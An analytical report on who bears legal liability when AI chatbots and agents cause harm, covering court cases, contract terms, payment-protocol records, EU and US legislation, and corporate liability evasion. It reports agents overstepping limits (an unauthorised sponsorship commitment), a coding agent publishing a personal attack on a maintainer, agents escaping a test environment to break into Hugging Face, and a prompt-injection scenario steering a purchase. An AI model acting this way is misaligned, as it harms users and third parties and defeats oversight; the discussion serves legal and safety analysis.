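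*From Fine Print to Machine Code* (Stern and Greenwood, 2025) describes a hypothetical shopping bot that orders 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. Nearly every US state has adopted a uniform act that lets a person undo a mistake she made while dealing with a company's automated system, provided that the system gave her no chance to correct it, she acts promptly and she keeps no benefit from the purchase. The right covers the customer's own errors, and it is unclear whether a mistake by the bot would count. A company can't remove this right through its terms, but it can prevent the right from arising by adding a confirmation screen.

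### How courts have treated disclaimers

A disclaimer helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia trial court decided in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit that had nothing to do with the radio host Mark Walters, and its answer included the false claim that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation, and the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

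In Walters v. OpenAI, the court ruled for OpenAI partly because no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken ChatGPT's answer about Walters as fact. OpenAI warned users about errors, and ChatGPT had told the journalist during the conversation that it couldn't open the document he asked about. He soon established that the story was false and never published it. The court also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless, citing its efforts to reduce errors and warn users, and no damage for which Walters could recover. OpenAI would probably have won even without the disclaimers.

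Walters had never agreed to OpenAI's terms for this exchange, but the warnings still hurt his case because defamation depends on what the reader understands, and the reader had seen the warnings. When a third party loses money or is injured, the harm does not depend on whether the user saw a warning. The brother, for example, loses half of the $2,000 paid on the forged invoice, whatever his sister has read.

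A regional court in Munich took a much stricter view of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The court held Google directly liable and granted an interim injunction on 28 May 2026 (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*). The overviews had falsely associated two publishing companies with scams and subscription traps. The AI had confused the companies with other businesses, and none of the pages it linked to made the connection.

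Google argued that users could check the links in its AI Overviews and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the court rejected this because each overview made sense on its own and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. Only Google could compare an overview with its sources before users saw it. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone regarded it as unreliable. That point applies to much AI marketing, since a company that promotes its AI's answers as convenient can't easily argue that users shouldn't have believed them.

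Checking the links might not have helped readers anyway. According to The Decoder, the AI startup Oumi found that the linked sources failed to support 56% of the overviews' *correct* answers, so a reader who found no support for a claim would have learned little about whether it was true.

The two courts answered somewhat different questions. The Georgia case concerned damages over a single answer to a sceptical journalist, while the Munich publishers wanted Google to stop making false statements to the public. A claimant who seeks an injunction in Germany doesn't have to prove carelessness. The Munich ruling was not final, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal.

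The argument that users can check a chatbot's answers had already failed in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days, but linked to a page on the airline's website with the opposite rule. The tribunal saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another, and ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$650 in damages. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms but didn't supply the relevant ones, so the case doesn't settle whether such terms could have protected it.

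Air Canada is better known for arguing that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that the law should instead treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, who would answer for it as a company answers for its human staff. This works well for chatbots like Air Canada's, which speak to customers on the company's behalf, but consumer agents such as Dots and Muse act for the user. If the user counts as the deployer, the same principle might make her liable for the agent's purchases, as OpenAI's terms already do. Schneier seems to expect more from the companies, asking why anyone would trust a payment agent if Visa won't take responsibility for purchases the customer didn't want.

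OpenAI has also relied on its terms in defending a lawsuit over a user's death. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, some of them about methods of self-harm. His parents sued for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*). Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that the company also blamed misuse and cited the limits on liability in its terms.

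OpenAI's terms require anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission and make people use its output at their "sole risk". Both clauses look weak here, because minors can generally cancel contracts under California law and the Restatement gives no effect to waivers in product liability claims for personal injury. The misuse argument is more serious because it doesn't depend on a valid contract. OpenAI can point to its rules against using ChatGPT for self-harm, and to the repeated advice to get help, as evidence about who was at fault. The family can reply that OpenAI detected the danger 100 times and could have ended the conversation, which was the safer design.

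No court had ruled on these defences by February 2026, when a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, combined the case with others against OpenAI. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 suits and notes that Murphy put them on hold until a trial judge took over. The Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists one from First County Bank, which represents the estate of Suzanne Adams. Her son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT that, the suit alleges, fed his delusions. Adams was not the one using ChatGPT, so OpenAI will find it harder to argue that she accepted its terms.

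Some defence lawyers doubt that disclaimers will persuade a jury. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, warn companies that "disclaimers and licensing terms fade into the background" once jurors see internal documents about design choices. Their cases are hypothetical, and law firms have a commercial interest in emphasising legal risk.

### Why warnings disappeared from chatbots' answers

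Medical disclaimers have become rare in chatbots' answers, even though adding them may be an easy way for developers to reduce their liability. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave successive models from several companies 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images, including mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. They checked the answers for any statement that the model was not a doctor or could not replace one. The share of answers to the health questions that included such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For the images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

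Competition probably explains part of this. A user who keeps seeing the disclaimer "I'm not a doctor" may switch to a chatbot that answers without one. Improving accuracy may also have made the warnings seem less necessary.

The companies have kept disclaimers outside the answers. OpenAI warns in its service terms that it doesn't intend its products for diagnosing or treating illness, and Google tells people in a notice not to rely on Gemini for medical advice. The study counted only disclaimers within the answers, so it would have missed a permanent notice at the bottom of the screen. Because hardly anyone reads the terms, a clause there doesn't annoy users, but it also prevents little harm, and a court may well find it inadequate as a warning. It can still support an argument that the user shouldn't have relied on the answer. This is close to what the theory of blame relocation predicts,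 except that the developer gives up some legal protection to keep the product pleasant to use.

### When a developer gains by accepting liability

Developers sometimes take on liability that the law might have left with their customers. OpenAI promises business customers of its programming interface and Enterprise products that it will cover claims that the output infringes intellectual property, such as copyright. Customers lose this cover if they disabled, ignored or didn't use the relevant filters and safety features, or should have known that the output was likely to infringe. Microsoft made a similar promise to business customers of its Copilot products in 2023, if they used its built-in filters.

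Suppose a company's lawyers fear that using an AI model will bring an average of $50 a year in copyright claims for each employee. The developer knows its training data and filters, and expects only $10. If it promises to pay these claims, it takes on $10 of cost and makes the product worth $50 more to the customer, so it can gain up to $40. The developer profits from taking the liability back because the customer overestimates it fivefold, whereas in the earlier model it profited from leaving liability with consumers because they counted only a fraction of it.

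Buyers can also infer from the promise something about quality that they couldn't observe directly. A rival whose model infringes more often, with expected claims of $60, would lose $10 by matching the offer.

The condition about filters stops customers from becoming careless once somebody else is paying. If switching off the filter raised expected claims to $80, an unconditional promise would be a bad deal for the developer. This resembles the compromise in which a developer pays only if the expert checked the AI's output, but it is easier to enforce because software can record whether a filter was on but can't easily record whether a doctor thought carefully.

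These promises are narrow. OpenAI excludes its beta services and a synthetic voice tool, and the cover doesn't include injuries or mistaken payments. The promises also go to businesses, which have lawyers to ask for them. But a developer could make a comparable promise to consumers, such as refunding a payment on a forged invoice if the user hadn't turned off the check on new payees.

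## Records that show who authorised an action

Disputes over AI agents often depend on attribution, which means tracing an AI system's action to a particular person or company. Courts do this with records, many of which belong to companies that may have to pay for the harm. For example, if a company promises to refund mistaken payments unless the user turned off a safety check, that promise is hard to enforce when nobody can prove whether the check was on.

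### Following one payment

Suppose the woman with the budgeting app asks its agent to buy a dehumidifier for under $300 while she is at work. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open standard for purchases like this. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out six steps for the payment.

1. The agent turns her request into "mandates", documents that state what it may buy and how much it may pay. They include the agent's public key, a code that lets other companies recognise its signature.
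2. She approves the mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code. No language model may control this screen, which makes it hard for the agent to show her one limit and get her approval for another.
3. The agent chooses a machine, and the shop sends it a signed copy of the order. The agent then signs final mandates containing a hash of the order, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the order.
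4. The company that holds her payment details, such as a digital wallet, checks the final payment mandate against her limits and gives the agent a credential restricted to this purchase.
5. The shop checks the order against her limits, and its payment processor takes the money.
6. The shop and the processor issue receipts.

If she is present, she approves the final order herself instead of setting limits in advance.

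| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's identifier | Which agent signed the order | Which version of the model was running, and what it had read |
| Delegated credential | The agent had permission to spend, up to a limit | Whether the user realised how much she was allowing |
| Signed mandate | Somebody approved these terms in the user's name | Whether she read and understood them, and whether they matched her request |
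| Agent's action log | Which pages the agent opened and which commands it ran | Why it chose this product, and whether anyone edited the log |
| Shop's record | What the shop offered and the agent accepted | Whether a web page misled the agent |
| Bank's record | The amount, the payee and the time | What the user had asked for |

A delegated credential is a clear improvement on sharing a password. If a user gives an agent her bank login, the bank's records might show only that she logged in. With a restricted credential, she could prove that the agent tried to spend more than she allowed, which would help her argue that a payment was unauthorised. According to PayPal, AP2 also lets card issuers see whether an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

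The signed mandate is weaker evidence than it looks. AP2's published goals include "non-repudiable proof of intent from the user", meaning that the user couldn't credibly deny having authorised the purchase. But the agent writes the mandate, so if it misunderstood the user, she may sign a mandate that doesn't match what she wanted. The protocol also lets a shop rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's own credential, in which case the evidence that she agreed depends partly on the provider vouching for it.

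Suppose a review site contained hidden text claiming that only one brand of dehumidifier is safe in basements, and the agent then bought a useless $290 machine from the people who wrote the text. This is prompt injection, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, attributes to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. The signatures would still be valid and the purchase within the authorised limits, because the machine is a dehumidifier and costs less than $300. The trick might be visible in the agent's log, but only if the log included a copy of the page as the agent saw it.

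AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible, and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The spending limits cap the damage, and companies can add new kinds of limit to AP2 that could prevent some of it. If the woman's mandate had allowed payments only to accounts she had paid before, the forged plumber's invoice would have failed the check. A signed authorisation can therefore be a precaution as well as evidence against the user.

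### Who keeps the evidence

AP2's specification lists who may be able to produce these records in a dispute. The agent and the shop may have the record of the order. The agent, the wallet company, the card network and the payment processor may have the record of the payment. The user isn't on the list, so the woman may have to get her evidence from the app company that runs the agent, the same company she may want to sue. Her brother has even less access. The specification doesn't cover how long to keep the records or how to retrieve them.

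Technology and payment companies are now developing common standards. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, began work on agent identity and payments, starting from AP2 and a framework that Mastercard contributed. One aim is to distinguish users' actions clearly from agents' actions. Representatives of CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the identity group, and representatives of Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group (FIDO Alliance, 2026). The chairs have the necessary expertise, but some of their employers could face claims when an agent makes a mistake.

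A company that designs a log has a reason to record users' approvals more carefully than its model's errors. Approvals are also easier to record, because logging a tap on a button takes one line, whereas explaining an error may require the pages the agent read, the commands it ran and the exact version of the model.

Suppose the developer of the agent that causes $100 of harm per 1,000 tasks can log users' approvals for almost nothing. For $2, the developer could keep a full log, which would help its engineers find faults and reduce the harm to $80. But the full log would also show courts how often the agent was at fault, raising the developer's share of the liability from 30% to 70%.

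The full log would save society $18, but it would cost the developer $58 ($2 for the log and 70% of $80 in damages), compared with $30 if it logs only approvals. The developer therefore logs only approvals. It would switch to the full log if courts were more than 40% likely to make it pay for all the harm because its records were incomplete.

### The EU's rules on missing evidence

Under the European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal" once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that its product was defective. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets. They can also require the company to present the evidence in an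 understandable form instead of handing over a mass of raw data.

Suppose the agent deleted the brother's family photographs, a kind of loss the directive covers. He can show that they disappeared minutes after his sister asked the agent to free up storage, and he asks for a log of the agent's commands. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. It also presumes that the defect caused the loss if the loss is typical of that defect. The company can try to rebut both presumptions, but it will probably need the log to do so.

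The brother is in a weaker position if the log never existed, because the company can argue that it had nothing to disclose. He could still rely on a presumption for cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but he must show that a defect, or its link to his loss, is likely. He might instead show that the damage resulted from an obvious malfunction during ordinary use, or that the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent such damage. If such a rule required the log, the court could presume a defect from its absence alone.

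Routine deletion creates a similar problem. A victim has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days may have none left when she sues, and the directive doesn't set a minimum period for keeping them.

These presumptions don't help with the dehumidifier or the forged invoice, since the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

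### Why a developer may prefer not to investigate

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages AI companies from investigating and disclosing their products' risks. A company that tests its product can use the tests as evidence of reasonable care. But the results may also help a claimant prove that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger, which could lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. The EU's disclosure duty could add to this effect, because courts can't order a company to disclose results from tests it never ran.

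The way a developer releases a model also affects what victims can prove. If customers use the model through the developer's servers, the developer can log what they do with it. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anybody can run a copy elsewhere. Victims of a cyberattack may then struggle to prove which model the attacker used. This can make publishing the weights safer for the developer in court, even though it is the riskier way to release a model.

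Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability might make this worse. Under negligence, a court might find that releasing a dangerous model's weights was itself careless. Under strict liability, care is irrelevant, so the developer gains more from hiding the link between model and harm, and nothing offsets that gain. This qualifies the earlier result that strict liability rewards precautions a court can't see, because that result assumes the victim can trace the harm to the developer.

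Ramakrishnan's argument rests on economic reasoning and experience with toxic substances, not on data about AI companies, and he cautions against assuming that these companies are purely self-interested. Developers sometimes disclose serious failures. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into some of its systems. Five days later, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. The evaluation group METR then found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack, after more than 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. But OpenAI made its report after the victim had announced the attack, and a company can much more easily keep quiet about a fault that nobody outside it has noticed.

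Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make a liable developer pay extra damages if it had failed to investigate or disclose the harm, or had not hired independent evaluators. He doubts that this would be enough, and favours regulation that requires developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt. Some existing rules are a step towards this, such as California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents.

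### The AI AGENT Act

On the day of OpenAI's report, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), whose full title is *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would require large online platforms to accept consumer agents that their users have authorised, and companies offering such agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). When releasing an earlier draft, Warner's office (2026) said that agents would have to make clear to websites that they had valid authorisation.

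The U.S. Senate's June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) covers platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. The FTC would make rules so that platforms can verify an agent's request for access and users can easily revoke their permission. An agent would have to keep real-time records of what it does, show them to the user on request and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. No contract, terms of use or user consent could waive these duties. A company could still state that users are responsible for everything the agent does, but this wouldn't release the agent from its duty of care.

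However, the draft places these duties on the agent, which it defines as software, and nobody can sue software. The company offering the agent must take "reasonable measures" to ensure compliance. When enforcing the law, the FTC would count a "pattern or practice" of violations against the company, but a single mistaken payment would not qualify.

The draft's rules on evidence also favour companies in some respects. A company with a certificate from a recognised body would be presumed to have complied, whereas the EU's presumptions work against companies. Only the user has a right to see the agent's records, and she can tell the agent to delete them, so the woman could delete the evidence her brother needs. A working group would look for ways to prevent harm from agents' fraud, misuse and honest mistakes, but its brief mentions only harm to businesses and the government.

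The bill as introduced keeps the non-waivable duties, the records and the benefit of certification, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. It doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or how consumers, sellers, platforms and agent companies should share the loss when an authenticated agent exceeds its authority. Prompt injection raises the same question. The bill also doesn't establish who pays if a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets one that costs far more than she expected. Nor does it cover agents that control the user's browser and appear to websites as the user.

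The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* noted that the technical systems the draft relied on were not yet in place. Warner has also asked the Treasury to develop rules for agents with access to bank accounts and payments, according to Biometric Update's *US senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*.

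### Reconstructing a shared plan

If Congress leaves courts to divide the losses, judges will need a way to turn an AI agent's records into findings of fault. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that judges reconstruct the plan the human and the agent appeared to share, and find where the agent departed from it. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on how people plan and act together. Yao claims only that people rely on an AI as if it shared their intentions, not that it really does.

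For each harmful step, a court would ask four questions about the log:

- Did the person give the agent an overall goal?
- Does a chain of recorded sub-goals or commands connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's stated scope and permissions?
- Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that is irreversible or affects a third party, without confirmation?

If the chain is intact but the user never authorised the step, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. The user isn't automatically liable for methods they neither controlled nor knowingly approved, and the developer or deployer may be liable for letting the agent use them. If the agent has replaced the user's goal with another, Yao compares it to an employee who has abandoned the job to pursue their own business. The user is not liable, and the developer faces strict product liability. When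 the AI only gives advice and a person, such as a lawyer, follows it, fault depends largely on how clearly the system showed its uncertainty and sources.

In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay that, but eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. The sponsorship served the goal he had set, but the agent made a major financial commitment without asking him. The companies behind the agent might be liable if they set no spending cap and required no confirmation. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to sign contracts.

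It is harder to show who authorised an action when records are poor. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution to a project. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about its work, gave it few instructions, and didn't review the post. Yao expects the evidence to consist of fragments such as settings, drafts, comments and timestamps.

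Even those fragments could be enough to answer three of the questions. The operator had set a goal, the agent had permission to blog, and it published claims about a third party without confirmation. But a court would need a record of the intermediate steps to know whether the agent attacked the maintainer to get its code accepted or had taken up a new aim. That determines whether the operator could share the liability.

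Yao would let courts hold missing logs against whoever controlled the logging. In this case that might be the operator, because the agent reportedly ran in a setup like OpenClaw, software that people host themselves. Missing logs could then count against the operator even if the model was at fault. The rule would also give developers a new way to shift blame, by leaving the log settings to users. Yao would also treat inadequate logging as evidence of a defective design. That should count against a developer that turns logging off by default, but perhaps not against one that provides a good log and lets users disable it.

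The four questions also don't reveal the trick in the dehumidifier case, because the user set a goal, the agent's steps led towards it, and the purchase stayed within her limits. Unless the log includes the malicious page, this looks like an ordinary purchase that disappointed the buyer. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions, and that the companies most likely to face liability often control the main evidence.

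In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) suggest that courts treat an AI system's pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its predictions as one for foresight, and its safety features as evidence of care. Courts would then map the links among developers, deployers, users and AI systems. This could help when agents delegate work to each other. In their example, a user asks for a market report, and the agent launches others that copy protected material on a huge scale. AP2's current version doesn't cover delegation between agents, and Warner's draft would prohibit passing authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission.

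### Privacy and one-sided evidence

Good attribution reduces harm when it holds people responsible for risks they control. Users have more reason to set sensible limits if an agent can be traced to them, and fraudsters have more reason not to use one. Victims may also get their money back sooner. If the signed limit was $300 and the agent spent $900, a bank can see that the agent exceeded its limit without finding out what went wrong inside the model.

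But a complete log of a household agent's work could include the family's emails, purchases, bank balances and medical appointments. The EU directive also lets a defendant request evidence from the claimant. The court must keep the request proportionate, but the brother might still have to hand over private records to pursue a claim for his photographs. AP2 protects some privacy during the purchase by making the agent show each company only the limits that company needs to check. A shop verifying the dehumidifier order doesn't have to learn what else the woman lets her agent buy.

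Keeping less information protects privacy, but what a company leaves out affects who gets blamed. If it keeps the user's approval but deletes the pages the agent read, the record can be accurate and still make the user look responsible for the agent's mistake, which might leave her worse off than having no record.

Yao recommends storage that reveals tampering. A company could, for example, send a hash of each log entry to an independent body. The body wouldn't need to see the family's emails, but the hash would no longer match if the company later edited the entry. This would protect the evidence the company collected, but it couldn't recover a web page the company never saved.

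## Dividing a product among several companies

When several companies build an agent, the records of one mistaken payment may be spread among them. A single developer could train the model, write the app, connect it to the bank and run everything on its own servers. Four companies could also do one job each, and the woman with the budgeting app might never notice the difference.

Companies usually divide the work because they have different resources and expertise. A payments company, for example, already has the licences and years of fraud data, and an app company knows more about household bills than a model developer does. But dividing the work also changes which company a court can hold responsible.

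| How the agent reaches the user | Who could have stopped the forged invoice | What the developer can argue |
|---|---|---|
| One company builds and runs everything | That company | Mainly that the user was careless |
| An app company builds on a model that the developer hosts | Both companies | The app company left out the payee check |
| The app company adds another firm's payment tool | All three companies | The model only passed on an instruction, and the payment tool accepted it |
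| The customer downloads the model and runs it | Mostly the customer | It lost control once the customer had a copy |

A forged invoice can get past three companies because each expects another to check it. Suppose again that $30 of error checking would prevent $40 of harm, and that three firms each expect to pay a third of the damages. A firm that installed the checking alone would spend $30 to save itself about $13, so none does. They could agree to share the cost, but they would all have to know what the checking was worth. A court could instead put the whole loss on the firm that should have done the checking, but that helps only if the firms can predict which one the court will choose.

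### Components and modifications

Under the 1998 Restatement, the seller of a component is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the seller substantially took part in integrating it into the finished product and that integration made the product defective. A general-purpose model that works as documented may not be defective in itself, so its developer has a legal reason to avoid helping its customers with design. If its engineers helped the app company decide which payments need a second check, users would probably be safer, but the developer could be liable if the app's design proved defective.

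The EU's product liability directive gives component makers a similar defence when the defect comes from the design of the finished product. A business that counts as the manufacturer because it substantially modified a product isn't liable for defects in parts its modification didn't affect. This exception is easy to apply to a car with new brakes, but harder if the app company retrains a model on its customers' bills and the agent later deletes somebody's photographs. Retraining can change numbers throughout the model, so each company could plausibly blame the other.

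Consenting to a modification counts as control under the directive, so a developer that sells retraining as a service probably stays liable for the result. A developer is more likely to avoid liability if customers make a change that its licence forbids. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a model bill from a group that campaigns on AI risks, would reduce this difference for the most powerful AI models by treating the developer as the manufacturer unless someone altered the model both substantially and unforeseeably. People often strip the safety training from downloadable models, so a developer could hardly claim that this change was unforeseeable.

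### Downloadable weights and self-hosted agents

There are good reasons to let customers run a model themselves. A hospital may be unwilling to send patient records to an outside server. A business that depends on an agent may want a copy that its supplier can't change or withdraw. Cost is another reason. Character.AI, the chatbot company in the *Garcia* case, cut its spending partly by retraining open-weight models, which anyone can download, instead of developing its own, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

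Publishing the weights also reduces a developer's control, since the developer can't repair every copy. The EU directive's exemption for free and open-source software protects the original developer, but a business that builds the software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects. It is less clear how the exemption applies to a company that gives a model away to attract paying customers.

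Suppose a developer can host an agent and spend $15 per 1,000 tasks on monitoring and fixes, which keeps expected harm at $60. The developer pays for all of that harm, so hosting costs it $75. If it offers the agent as a download instead, it saves the $15, but expected harm rises to $100. Courts make the developer pay $20 of this and customers the other $80. Customers also gain privacy they value at $10, so the download's net cost to society is $90, compared with $75 for hosting.

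Customers who understood their liability and could pay it in full would pay $80 less for the download. With its own $10 of damages, the developer would bear the full $90 and choose hosting. But small firms that could pay only a tenth of their liability would pay just $8 less. The download would then cost the developer only $18, and victims would be left with $72 of uncompensated harm. If customers valued the privacy at more than $25, as a hospital might, the download would be better for society.

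### What business contracts do

The Future of Life Institute claims that developers "routinely" use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can't test or fix the underlying model. It names no such contract in its summary of the bill, but some standard terms fit the description. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 required customers to cover third-party claims related to the applications they built, and generally capped OpenAI's liability at a year's fees. Meta's 2024 licence for its Llama 3 models required users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the models. The Apache and MIT licences, which many other open-weight models use, disclaim liability but don't require ordinary users to provide an indemnity.

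Developers also take on liability from their customers, as OpenAI and Microsoft do with their copyright promises. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that cloud computing companies routinely indemnify low-risk uses. The institute's claim is therefore about half right. Developers have accepted liability they can estimate and left customers liable for what the customers' own products do. That is reasonable when the customer's choices cause the harm, but less reasonable when an error in the model does, because the customer may be unable to find the error.

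The Hyperdimensional essay favours dividing AI risk mainly through contracts. AI systems would negotiate terms for each use, perhaps more generous for a florist than for a hospital, and companies that took part would be shielded from tort claims. One reader objected that this misses the main question of what a careless developer owes an injured person with whom it has no contract. The essay suggests that contracts could provide for third parties, but the woman's brother would have no part in the negotiation, and neither company would have much reason to bargain for him.

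An indemnity also protects a developer less than its wording suggests. The victim can still sue the developer, which must then recover the money from the app company. If the app company has $1 million, its promise to cover a $100 million claim is worth $1 million at most. A developer with small customers therefore gains more from keeping its own share of the fault low, such as by giving up control, than from a strongly worded contract. For the same reason, banning these indemnities, as the institute proposes, would leave much of the problem unsolved. If both companies are large, a ban might mostly change the price of the model.

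### When a company can't pay

Shavell set out the general problem in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Suppose an app company has $1 million in assets and its product has a 1% chance of causing $100 million in harm, so the expected harm is $1 million. The company can't lose more than it has, so it expects to pay only 1% of $1 million, or $10,000. It would therefore turn down a $20,000 precaution that removed the risk.

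The company can also undercut richer competitors. A firm with $100 million in assets would expect to pay the full $1 million for the same risk, $990,000 more than the small firm. Competition can therefore push the riskiest products towards the companies least able to pay for accidents, even if nobody plans it.

Negligence handles this problem better than strict liability, as long as courts can see whether the company took the precaution. Suppose an $8,000 safeguard would halve the risk. Under strict liability, it would save the small company only $5,000 of its $10,000 expected payment, so the company would leave it out. Under negligence, a company that installed the safeguard would owe nothing, so the small company would save the full $10,000 and would install it. If the safeguard cost $12,000, the company would leave it out under either rule, although society would gain a net $488,000 from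 it.

Suppose a developer with $100 million could sell the product itself or supply the small company. If it sells directly, it expects to pay the full $1 million. If it supplies the small company and courts assign it 30% of the fault, it expects to pay $300,000, while the small company still expects to pay $10,000. Victims bear the other $690,000 unless the law lets them collect it from the developer. Hay and Spier found a similar shortfall when consumers are insolvent.

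### Evidence from hazardous industries

Companies that handle dangerous materials have faced this choice for decades. In a research grant summary, Rausser describes large firms that responded to liability by moving hazardous processes into separate subsidiaries or by buying what they needed from outside suppliers. These subsidiaries and suppliers typically had too little money to pay for an accident.

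Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied work that can make people ill many years later. The delay gives a company time to pay out its profits and close before anyone sues. They examined whether small corporations multiplied in riskier industries as American liability rules grew stricter in the 1970s, and estimated that efforts to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the US by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980.

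Counting firms is an indirect way to measure evasion, because higher liability can also change a market in ways that attract new firms able to pay damages. Later evidence was mixed. Alberini and Austin's *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared unintended pollution releases as states adopted different liability laws. Strict liability made releases rarer and less severe, which suggests that many firms took more care. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow.

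A 1998 Supreme Court ruling, *United States v. Bestfoods*, provided a more direct test by making it harder to make parent companies pay to clean up their subsidiaries' hazardous waste. Some regional appeals courts had held parents liable more readily than others, so the ruling gave parents new protection in some parts of the country and changed little elsewhere. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared the two groups before and after the ruling, and found that subsidiaries whose parents gained protection increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9%.

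Akey and Appel report that the increase in emissions came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries, and they found no evidence that production had changed. The plants had invested less in reducing pollution. Sussman (2019), in a conference commentary on the study titled *Discussion*, puts the fall in production-related abatement at 15% to 17%. This is the best evidence that protecting a larger company from a smaller one's liabilities reduces care, although the rise in emissions was modest. The subsidiaries presumably still had reasons to be careful, since they faced regulators and had reputations and assets to lose.

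According to FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA*, *Bestfoods* left a parent company liable if a court disregards the separation between parent and subsidiary under ordinary corporate law, or finds that the parent itself ran operations related to pollution. A parent whose engineers know how to handle waste safely therefore has a reason to keep them away from the subsidiary's plant. A model developer similarly has a reason not to help design its customers' apps.

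Large chemical groups keep their most polluting work in subsidiaries. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes an analysis by Lee and Bansal of 7,400 US businesses owned by 67 such groups. The pattern doesn't prove a motive, because a group may have bought plants that were already separate companies. Harm from AI can come to light sooner than harm from chemicals. A mistaken payment, for example, is usually discovered within weeks, which leaves a company less time to shut down first, although some AI start-ups could shut down that quickly.

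### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI's parent, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

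Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, writes that by Character.ai's own account, its business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. In 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing, while its revenue never passed $5.3 million a month, Bot Mutiny reports. The reason it ran out of money makes little difference to people with claims against it.

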